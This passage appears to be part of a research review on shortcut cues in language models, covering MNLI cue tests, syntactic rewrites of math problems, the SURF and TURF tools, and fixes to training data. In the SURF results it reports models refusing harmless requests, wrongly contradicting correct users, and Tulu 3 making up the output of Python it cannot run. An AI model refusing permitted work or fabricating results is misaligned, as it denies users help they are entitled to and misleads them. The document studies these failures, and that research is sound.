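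| Words left in the item | R, MNLI style | R, cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |

All eight models, including Grok 4.7 and the hosted models, kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the mathematics items when nouns were missing. All seven models tested with only nouns and verbs showed the opposite pattern. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items were new.

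The size of the effect is less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's advantage on MNLI-style items was only 4 points, which means little with samples this small. All eight models answered the same items, so their results are not independent. The two styles also differ in length as well as in cues, and most items had a single human label. The cue-free items may still contain some cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that hypotheses written by language models have their own cues, such as "There" for entailment.

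Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such tests measure the benchmark as much as the model. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the tests about shortcuts. They show that a model can use cues in MNLI when the nouns are removed, but not that it relies on those cues when it has the whole sentence. On intact items without those cues, every model scored between 93% and 98%, so none of them needed the cues to draw the inference.

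Models can also retain performance for reasons unrelated to cues. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed, most likely because they had learned the answers from other biomedical text.

### Mathematics problems in a simpler form

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) apply the idea of a syntactic shortcut to arithmetic. They argue that models treat problems with similar grammar as similar problems, and so use a familiar method where it doesn't apply. They tested five small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of school-level word problems.

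The researchers collected the problems each model got wrong and converted every problem into a dependency tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. For each failed problem, they found the solved problem with the most similar tree. They then asked LLaMA-3 8B, one of the five models, to rewrite the failed problem using the solved problem's structure, and gave the new version to the model that had failed.

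Mistral-7B failed one problem about how many 7-dollar toys Roger could buy with what was left of 68 dollars "if he spent 47 bucks on a new game". It solved a rewritten version in which the statement that he spends 47 dollars on the game comes first and the question follows separately.

The method recovered 1,837 answers across the five models and four datasets, from 2 for Qwen on MultiArith to 279 for Mistral on ASDiv. These are the results for GSM8K, the dataset with the longest and most varied problems of the four:

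| Model | Solved originally | Failures recovered | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 109 | 13% |
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 154 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 151 | 22% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 57 | 28% |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4% | 103 | 32% |

Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems that each model had failed, and the models still failed most of them. They added the newly correct answers to each model's original score and reported the total as its new accuracy, a gain of 4 to 12 points on GSM8K. This method could not lower a score, but the models would probably have failed some of the problems they had solved if those had been rewritten too.

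The experiment also didn't include ordinary paraphrases for comparison. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased GSM8K problems without trying to match the grammar of solved ones. For 17.2% of the problems GPT-4o had originally got wrong, it usually answered the paraphrases correctly. This figure is within the range in the table, though the models and methods differ. Any clear rewording would likely have recovered some of the answers.

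### Complexity and length

Williamson and colleagues also measured how complex each problem was, using a theory of why people find some sentences hard to read. The score has three parts. "Discourse" counts the content words, which here means nouns, names, numbers and verbs. "Integration" counts how many of these stand between a word and the word it depends on. "Storage" counts the grammatical expectations still open at a given point, such as a subject waiting for its verb. The combined score is

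total integration / total discourse + highest storage / number of words + total discourse

The researchers call this score independent of length, but its last term, discourse, is a plain count of content words. Their example, "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", has five content words and an integration cost of 1, so discourse adds 5 to the score and integration adds 0.2. For a longer problem, the count will outweigh the other terms even more.

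On GSM8K, the failed problems scored 2.8 to 5.2 points higher than the solved ones in all five models. This difference may reflect little more than a few extra content words in the failed problems. Longer problems tend to contain more numbers and steps, which would make them harder whatever their grammar. On MultiArith, where the wording is more uniform, the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

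### Difficulty or a shortcut

The mathematics results show that some problems are easier for small models in a simpler form, but they don't establish that the models relied on a grammatical shortcut. The rewriting changed more than grammar. In Roger's problem "bucks" became "dollars", and a story about a birthday trip to the circus lost most of its background. These changes could have helped a model by giving it less to keep track of. Williamson and colleagues checked only final answers, so they can't tell whether a model failed because it recognised a familiar pattern and applied the method that usually goes with it.

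Showing that a model relies on a shortcut would require problems in which the familiar pattern leads to a particular wrong answer, as in HANS. For example, "Sam has 12 pens and buys 4" and "Sam has 12 pens and loses 4" have the same part-of-speech tags. If a model had seen that pattern almost entirely in addition problems and answered 16 to both, it would be following the pattern. If it answered both correctly but failed on long, tangled sentences, the difficulty of those sentences would better explain its errors.

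*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by difficult syntax from those caused by another shortcut, guessing from what usually happens in the world. Its test sentences put one clause inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six nested clauses. Each has a counterpart with the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Accuracy should fall on both versions if the structure is hard to follow, but a model that guesses from plausibility should do worse on the unlikely one.

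For three models that answered without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Accuracy on the plausible and implausible versions was similar at first, but by six clauses it was more than 9 points higher on average for the plausible ones. Most of the fall therefore occurred in both versions, though the models seem to have relied more on guessing from plausibility as the grammar got harder. The two versions also use different nouns and verbs, which may account for some of the gap. Extended reasoning improved accuracy, but in their written reasoning the models still sometimes favoured the plausible reading over the one the grammar required.

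## Phrasing cues left by post-training data

The cues in SNLI and MNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Post-training data can also contain cues, because developers combine many datasets and each has its own typical phrasing. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one such mixture. The Allen Institute for AI made the Tulu 3 models by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, starting with instruction tuning on 939,344 prompts from 19 datasets. The prompts include 107,276 coding prompts from Evol CodeAlpaca, 64,312 mathematics prompts from NuminaMath-TIR, and the Flan prompts that Shaib and colleagues used in their benchmark.

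*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls each of these datasets a chunk. Developers add a chunk to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples demonstrate the behaviour but seldom show when it is inappropriate. If the prompts in a chunk also share a style, the model can treat that style as a cue and may then produce the behaviour for unrelated prompts in the same style.

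One user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room. The model treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Solving riddles is a good behaviour, but the model applied it in the wrong context.

This account is broader than Shaib and colleagues' account. The cue can be any feature of a prompt, including its vocabulary, layout or language, and it triggers a kind of response, such as code or a refusal. A syntactic template associated with one task would be a special case.

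### SURF, a search for misplaced behaviour

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) is an automated search for prompts that trigger a behaviour where it doesn't belong. Researchers can use it on closed models because it only requires sending prompts and reading the replies. They start with a rubric that describes the failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right, and a list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues used a language model to extract these attributes from Tulu 3's training prompts.

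The search then repeats five steps:

1. The program draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts to fit them.
2. The target model answers every prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
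5. In the next round, the program draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the program has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two ask about inventions and the third mentions a car, the weights are 170 for inventions and 40 for cars. The next round will draw the invention attribute about four times as often as the car attribute.

Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches settle on different attributes, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel. At those settings, they would try between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts for each combination of model and behaviour.

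### Results for the models of early 2026

The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs that violated each rubric. "Analysis" means focusing on a problem and ignoring the user's other needs, such as help with distress. "Rebuttal" means wrongly contradicting the user.

| Model | Unneeded refusal | Rebuttal | Analysis | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
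| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tulu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates describe the 75 outputs selected by a search for the worst replies among tens of thousands of prompts, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that every one of those outputs was an unwarranted refusal, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often the model refused harmless requests from its users. A zero doesn't rule out a failure, since Murray and colleagues also show GPT-5.1 answering a list of plans for different kinds of weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") with Python code.

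Comparisons between the models are also uncertain. The attributes came from Tulu 3's training prompts, so the search may be better at finding that model's cues. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested. It had the lowest scores for refusal and rebuttal, perhaps partly because it rated its own refusals and corrections as reasonable.

The failures seem repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, made 20 slightly reworded versions of each prompt and sampled 100 replies to each version. Except in the search for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only a little. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude (standing instructions placed before the user's message) greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

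### A failure with no clear grammatical pattern

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave the same sum as the correction. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of rewordings of a similar question, 20 times each, and saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in how often Haiku said the sum was wrong.

Some of their rewordings come close to the SYNONYM test, because they change one word and keep the part-of-speech tags:

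| Question | Share of replies rejecting the sum |
|---|---|
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it valid that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it right that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it accurate that 2+5=7? | 100% |

All five questions have the same tags and ask the same thing, yet Haiku always accepted the sum in two of them and always rejected it in the other three. A rule based only on tags would treat them alike. The numbers also mattered, since in the original wording Haiku rejected most small sums but tended to accept those that add a number to itself. A syntactic template therefore can't be the whole explanation for this failure. Nobody outside Anthropic can search Haiku's training data for the cause.

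### TURF, a way to trace a failure to training data

Tulu 3's developers published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for causes there. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from one bad reply and searches for the prompt feature that accompanied similar replies in the training data.

In a one-time preparation step, a language model writes ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response for every training example. Another model turns each attribute into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for attributes with similar meanings. The program then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

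To trace a failure, TURF first has a language model list ten attributes of the bad reply without access to the rubric. A judge with access to the rubric then picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. TURF withholds the rubric at first because a single judge tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

For each of the three, the program finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs in the matching examples. It then labels the failing prompt's attribute with the highest count as the trigger. In one example, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, but the model wrote code. The attribute "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000, compared with 312 for mentioning Python and 3 for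 being in Korean.

Unlike the definition Shaib and colleagues use, TURF's hit count doesn't adjust for how common a prompt feature is in the whole dataset. A feature shared by half of all training prompts would score about 500 even if it had no link to the behaviour. TURF also returns a trigger for every failure, including any that the training data did not cause. Its output is therefore a hypothesis that needs further testing.

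### Formal vocabulary and code

Tulu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset.

That dataset supplies about 11% of the prompts, so "elucidate" appears there roughly seven times as often as the dataset's size would predict. But the word alone could not teach the model much, because even if every use were in a different prompt, only 1.6% of the coding prompts would contain it. It can explain the behaviour only if it is a sign of a wider habit of elaborate wording.

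This cue is mainly vocabulary. "Explain the causes of the war" and "Elucidate the causes of the war" have identical part-of-speech tags, so a model that writes code only for the second is responding to the word. Shaib and colleagues would call this a word-domain cue. Elaborate prompts may also have longer and more complex sentences, so grammar could contribute. The published evidence doesn't separate the two, because it consists of counts and examples of the behaviour, and the researchers didn't test prompts that differed only in formality.

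### LaTeX and imagined tools

The evidence is stronger for LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting mathematics. Murray and colleagues found that 23% of the prompts in NuminaMath-TIR contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of NuminaMath-TIR's responses also use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tulu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to make up the program's output.

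Given the dataset sizes in *Tulu 3*, these percentages come to about 14,800 LaTeX prompts in NuminaMath-TIR and 190 in the other mathematics datasets combined. A mathematics prompt with LaTeX therefore has an almost 99% chance of coming from NuminaMath-TIR, the dataset with the Python solutions.

To test the link, the researchers added LaTeX markup to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tulu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because its made-up results were often wrong. The effect persisted after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The test had no comparison model, so the clumsy markup itself could have caused some of the accuracy loss, but that would not explain the extra Python.

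The markup surrounds the words and numbers without changing their order. It might add a few symbols to the tag sequence, but the sentence's grammar stays the same, so the cue is typographic.

### A data-extraction layout and short answers

Tulu 3's training data also include tasks in which the model must extract information from a passage. The prompts contain phrases such as "You will be shown", labels such as "Context:", and instructions to give brief replies such as "YES". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, into this style but left out the instruction to reply briefly.

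Tulu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering with a single word instead of working through the problem, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The response length and accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little, so the new layout doesn't seem to make the questions much harder in general. But Qwen2-7B also differs from Tulu 3 in its pretraining, so this comparison is weaker than one between two versions of Tulu 3 trained with and without these tasks.

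Of the three traced cases, this one most resembles a syntactic template. "You will be shown" is a fixed phrase, so it always has the same part-of-speech tags, and it is associated with a particular task. But the experiment added the phrase, the labels and the layout together, so any of them could have produced the short answers.

A follow-up test could keep the layout and replace "You will be shown" with "They must be given", which has the same part-of-speech tags. It could also keep the original words but put them in one paragraph. If the answers stayed short only when those tags were present, regardless of the words and layout, syntax would be the likely cue.

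### How close the cues come to syntax

Murray and colleagues report several smaller cases in Tulu 3 as well. This table sorts some of them alongside the three main ones.

| Feature of the prompt | Response | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Unrequested code | Vocabulary |
| The name "iPhone 13" | Refusal to answer | Vocabulary |
| LaTeX markup | Imagined use of Python | Layout |
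| Two numbered mathematics problems | A closing hope that the answer is correct | Layout |
| "You will be shown" and "Context:" | Very short answers | Layout and fixed wording |
| "Write a Python function" | Code with no introduction | Fixed wording |
| Malay or Indonesian | Very short answers | Language |

None of these cases separates the effect of grammar from that of wording. The closest may be the question form "When did X invent Y?", which leads Tulu 3 to deny that X invented Y even when X did, but the training prompts share words as well as structure.

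The cases do support two premises of the narrower claim. First, real post-training data, and not only a specially built dataset, can link a prompt's surface form to a kind of response strongly enough to change a model's behaviour. Second, later training and larger models don't reliably remove such links. When Murray and colleagues compared Tulu 3's checkpoints, they found that preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some effects and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. The effects also appeared at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest model. A syntactic template that predicted a task as reliably as LaTeX predicts Python solutions could plausibly have a similar effect, but that needs its own test.

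### Cues that the data do not contain

Finding a pattern in the training data doesn't prove that the pattern caused a failure. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a different kind of cue, hints towards a wrong answer, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." They finetuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints. In chat format, the model then followed hints at least as often as Tulu 3 did after its full instruction tuning.

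The tendency to follow hints seems to predate post-training, since most of the pretrained models that Gupta and colleagues tested already did so in plain text. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Training on ordinary assistant examples apparently extended this behaviour to a new format.

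These hints point directly to an answer, whereas LaTeX has no obvious connection with running Python, so the same explanation is unlikely to apply to Tulu 3's imagined tools. But TURF would still identify a trigger if someone used it to trace a model's response to a hint.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make predictions from the data and then check them. They use Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. Their method groups prompts by features of a model's internal activity. For each group, it measures how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones, then subtracts the same difference for all other prompts. TURF's hit count lacks this comparison with the rest of the data.

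The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. Their predictions for particular groups of prompts accounted for 58% of the variation in how the model's responses changed. For example, the trained model was more likely to accept the premises of speculative physics questions, and it included more links in answers about sensitive topics. These cues are topics rather than sentence patterns, but the same comparison would work for prompts grouped by template.

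Reading the data is a poor substitute for such methods. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 small datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that training on each would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%. The datasets came from an automated search for data with unexpected effects, so people might do better with ordinary data. Still, a developer who reads a coding dataset is unlikely to notice that its formal wording could matter.

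### UNMASK and causal tests in classifiers

*UNMASK* tests whether a model uses a cue from its training data. It tests classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, so their outputs are easier to score than Tulu 3's open-ended replies.

GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether a hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A program can then check every example for the cue in the same way, whereas TURF relies on a language model's descriptions.

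On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate ones, leaving 172, and selected ten that predicted a label both in one part of a 5,000-example sample and in the rest.

They then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, used the ten cues. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a cue without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model judged the label without being told the correct one. They counted a cue as used by a classifier if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant average of more than 3 points.

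BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same results in three training runs. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points. These figures probably overstate the effect of each cue, because the rewrites often removed several at once. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites, drawn from this and another task, kept the correct label.

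The cue with the strongest correlation was a premise containing a word like "always" paired with a hypothesis containing a word like "never". Neither model passed the test for this cue, which *UNMASK* presents as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model.

That conclusion is too strong. The test used only 27 rewritten examples, and the estimated fall of about 7 points was close to the fall for negation. A test that small would detect a fall of that size only about a third of the time.

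Results on film reviews are stronger evidence for the same point. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" strongly predicted whether a review was favourable. But when GPT-4o removed such words and kept the review's overall opinion, none of the 13 word cues tested had a detectable effect on BERT's predictions, and the average change was less than one point. The rest of the review presumably gave BERT enough evidence.

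The confirmed cues on MNLI involve word overlap, negation and length, so *UNMASK* adds no direct evidence about part-of-speech templates. Its code can use only the text, without a part-of-speech tagger. With a tagger, a line of code could also check for a tag sequence. The rewriting step would then have to change the sentence structure while keeping the meaning and as many words as possible.

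## Changing the training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each domain of the training data, to stop models from linking templates to domains. They did not test this, since they trained no comparison models on more varied sentences. Other researchers have tested related changes, but mostly to reduce models' reliance on cues other than part-of-speech templates.

### Denied inventions

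Tulu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset used to train models to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them are questions that wrongly assume someone invented something, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the responses correct the mistake. The trained model also denies real inventions when the question has this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it.

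Those 250 prompts make up less than 0.03% of the instruction-tuning data. Another set of 220 prompts is used to train Tulu 3 to identify the Allen Institute for AI as its developer, but its output sometimes names the institute as the developer of other developers' models too.

To test what caused the false denials, Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of examples that paired false inventions with denials and real inventions with proper answers. Models denied real inventions less often when the data had fewer denials or more proper answers. Every model, apparently including those trained on none of the 250 prompts, still denied more than 90% of false inventions, so removing the prompts seems to have done little harm. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the false denials, so the 250 prompts were not their only source.

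The added examples had the same form as the denials but different answers, so the form no longer predicted a denial. As with the other cues in Tulu 3, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of grammar from that of wording.

### A stock phrase, and the effect of later training

Tulu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93% of responses to problems numbered "1." and "2." include the phrase. This behaviour is convenient to study because it is harmless.

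Murray and colleagues varied the share of these examples that kept the phrase, deleting it from the rest. Models that never saw the phrase in finetuning never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. With other mixtures, how often the models used it depended on the data. The researchers conclude that a model learns a probability of adding the phrase, which suggests that cleaning up some of the data can partly fix the problem.

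These experiments covered only supervised finetuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning generally left other cues in Tulu 3 in place, and the researchers found no simple way to predict whether a cue would get stronger or weaker. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction to the finetuning data will have the same effect after later training.

### Facts taught in varied wording

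O'Neill and colleagues provide better evidence that variety itself can help. They taught invented facts to Qwen3 models and graded each answer in two ways. For the question about a Zorvathine vessel holding liquid nitrogen, lenient grading accepts a reply that only states when the metal melts, but strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact without using it properly.

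When training repeated one statement in two formats, the gap was 27.4 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.4 points when training used 24 different prompts that asked for the fact or restated it, with the same 192 training steps. None of these prompts included a worked application, so the models had not seen the conclusions in training.

This result mainly concerns narrow recall. The facts were not divided into domains, and no sentence pattern predicted a type of answer. The prompts varied in vocabulary and format as well as grammar, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of syntactic variety.

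Even with varied wording, a model's average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the researchers taught it 20 facts, one after another. Variety can also slow learning, as Behnia and colleagues found with their small transformers.

### When more variety goes with worse results

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic datasets for training models to detect toxic requests. Datasets with more varied part-of-speech tags tended to produce worse detectors, with a correlation of about −0.66. The researchers also designed their own measure, the share of task-relevant features in a model's internal activity that a dataset activates. This measure had a correlation of about +0.93 with detector performance. They suggest that varied syntax adds stylistic noise without helping the model learn the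 task.

They measured syntactic variety as the number of different pairs of neighbouring tags divided by the total number of pairs. This ratio depends heavily on the amount of text. With 50 tags, only 2,500 different pairs are possible, so a dataset with 10,000 pairs can score at most 0.25 and one with 100,000 at most 0.025. If detectors trained on the larger datasets also performed better, the correlation with performance would be negative even if syntax had no effect. The choice of measure clearly matters for words, since the same ratio for word pairs correlated with performance at −0.33, while a measure of how evenly the pairs were distributed correlated at +0.57.

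The result is still a useful warning against adding syntactic variety for its own sake. It provides little evidence about shortcuts, because Li and colleagues did not measure whether any sentence pattern was more common in toxic requests, or test the detectors on prompts where the pattern suggested one label and the meaning another.

By contrast, *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that variety of style helped more than variety of topic when models learned to classify users' intents from synthetic dialogues. Both models tested improved significantly with varied style, but only one improved with varied topics, and only slightly. The researchers believe that varied style stops a model from linking a style to a particular intent. This explanation resembles the reasoning of Shaib and colleagues, but it is an interpretation of the accuracy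 scores, not a separate finding.

### Breaking the link between form and domain

These results are easier to reconcile if what matters is whether a sentence pattern still predicts the domain. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts about geography and 1,000 about cooking. The table compares four ways of distributing templates among them. The last column gives the ratio P(t|d)/P(t), from the definition of a spurious template, for the domain in which each template is most common.

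| Arrangement | Templates in total | Domain guessed correctly from the template | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template per domain | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Ten templates per domain, none shared | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| Twenty templates, each with 90 prompts from one domain and 10 from the other | 20 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Two templates, each divided equally between the domains | 2 | 50% | 1 |

Going from one template per domain to ten makes each domain much more varied, but a model can still identify the domain perfectly from the template alone. The ratio also stays the same. The last arrangement has only two templates, and neither gives any information about the domain.

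Unshared variety might still help a little. Each template now appears in 100 prompts instead of 1,000, so a model has more patterns to learn, and using the words may be easier. But a model could still learn all twenty patterns without being penalised. In the third arrangement, a model that followed the template would be wrong on 200 of the 2,000 prompts, so training would push it towards using the words.

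Adding syntactic variety within a domain is therefore most useful when the added patterns also occur in other domains. A developer could write cooking questions in the patterns typical of geography, and vice versa. The false denials in Tulu 3 needed the same kind of correction, with examples in which the same syntactic form leads to different answers.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this principle outside grammar in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with prompts that always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When test prompts renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, success typically fell to almost zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the models by the old names, success was about as high as on the original prompts, so the models could still solve the puzzles but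 were ignoring the new instructions.

Lin and colleagues next gave every training example four random words as names for the moves and explained them in the prompt. The models became much better at following new names, remained good at the original task, and did badly when scored by the old names. This worked because the correct answer changed with the wording. If the researchers had rephrased the instruction but kept the same four names, the models could have learned the task without using the instruction.

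### An early experiment with sentence structure

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) changed the training data for natural language inference to stop BERT from predicting that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added each original sentence and its swapped version to the training data as a pair labelled "not entailed".

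Adding 1,215 examples to the original 297,000 raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS items that contradict this assumption. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Accuracy also improved on structures that the added examples did not contain. On sentences with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", it rose from 33% to 83%.

Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining but had too few examples showing that it mattered for inference. This didn't hold for every structure, as accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%.

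Swapping subject and object, which directly contradicts the shortcut, helped the most. Adding passive sentences helped much less, and randomly shuffling the words did not help. Combining swapped and passive sentences made the set more varied but worked less well than swapping alone. Swapping also lowered accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the correct answer, as one would expect if the models were relying on the shortcut less.

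### Supervised finetuning, DPO and KTO

A developer could also keep the data and change the training method. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised finetuning (SFT) with two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse responses, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses labelled individually as good or bad.

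The researchers planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples, such as a date that appeared in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each cell gives average accuracy with 10% of the examples affected, then with 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
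| Mathematics: all answers from 1 to 5 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Questions on a document: a date | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Questions on a document: answer late in the text | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods, DPO and KTO, are often better for mathematics and SFT for questions about documents. That conclusion describes accuracy levels, but the change in accuracy as the share of training examples with the planted pattern rises from 10% to 90% is a better guide to how much the pattern matters. On mathematics, SFT already scored far lower at 10% and did not get worse as the pattern became more common. On documents, SFT scored highest when contamination was mild but fell the most as it increased.

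The training settings make even this comparison difficult. SFT went through the data three times, while DPO and KTO each went through it once. SFT's learning rate was also about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. DPO and KTO may therefore have changed the models less overall, so that the models also learned less from the misleading patterns. These patterns were also mainly in the responses, whereas a syntactic template is in the prompt. The study therefore gives developers little reason to choose one method over another to prevent syntactic shortcuts.

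Reinforcement learning may not have an inherent advantage either. Lin and colleagues found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their two games when the training examples included varied prompts and worked reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that performance in other domains first fell and then recovered as SFT on long reasoning examples continued, so comparisons based on a short run could make SFT look worse than it is. Their models reasoned better after this training but became less safe.

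### Costs and prior knowledge of the cue

Most of the successful corrections depended on knowing which cue to break. The main options compare as follows:

| Change | Main cost | Must the developer know the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove examples that contain the cue | May lose useful behaviour | Yes |
| Add examples with the same form and different answers | Writing and checking new examples | Yes |
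| Reword examples in many ways | More data, and sometimes slower learning | No, but the link may survive |
| Use the same templates across domains | Dividing the data into domains and rewriting prompts | Only that it is a template |
| Adjust training updates automatically | More computation and a clean validation set | Not for the training data |

Automatic searches can reduce the need to know the cues in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that finds the pairs of neighbouring words most strongly associated with a label. A language model then writes new examples that contain the same words but have a different label, until the words predict the original label only about half the time. A similar search could use tag sequences instead of words. SURF and TURF can also suggest cues, but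 they start from a type of failure or a bad reply.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce shortcut reasoning without specifying the cue. Their method compares the change each training example would make to the model with the change that would improve performance on a validation set. If the two changes point in different directions, or if the example mostly teaches the final answer rather than the reasoning, the method reduces the example's influence. It makes training take about 2.5 times as long.

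In tests of the method, 70% of the training examples followed a shortcut. On items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the method averaged 87.9% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for ordinary finetuning. But the model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the tasks used simple artificial rules, such as whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The method also used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. None of the eleven methods it was compared with simply added those examples to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain required the more complicated procedure. Someone also has to know enough about the shortcut to build a validation set that doesn't reward it.

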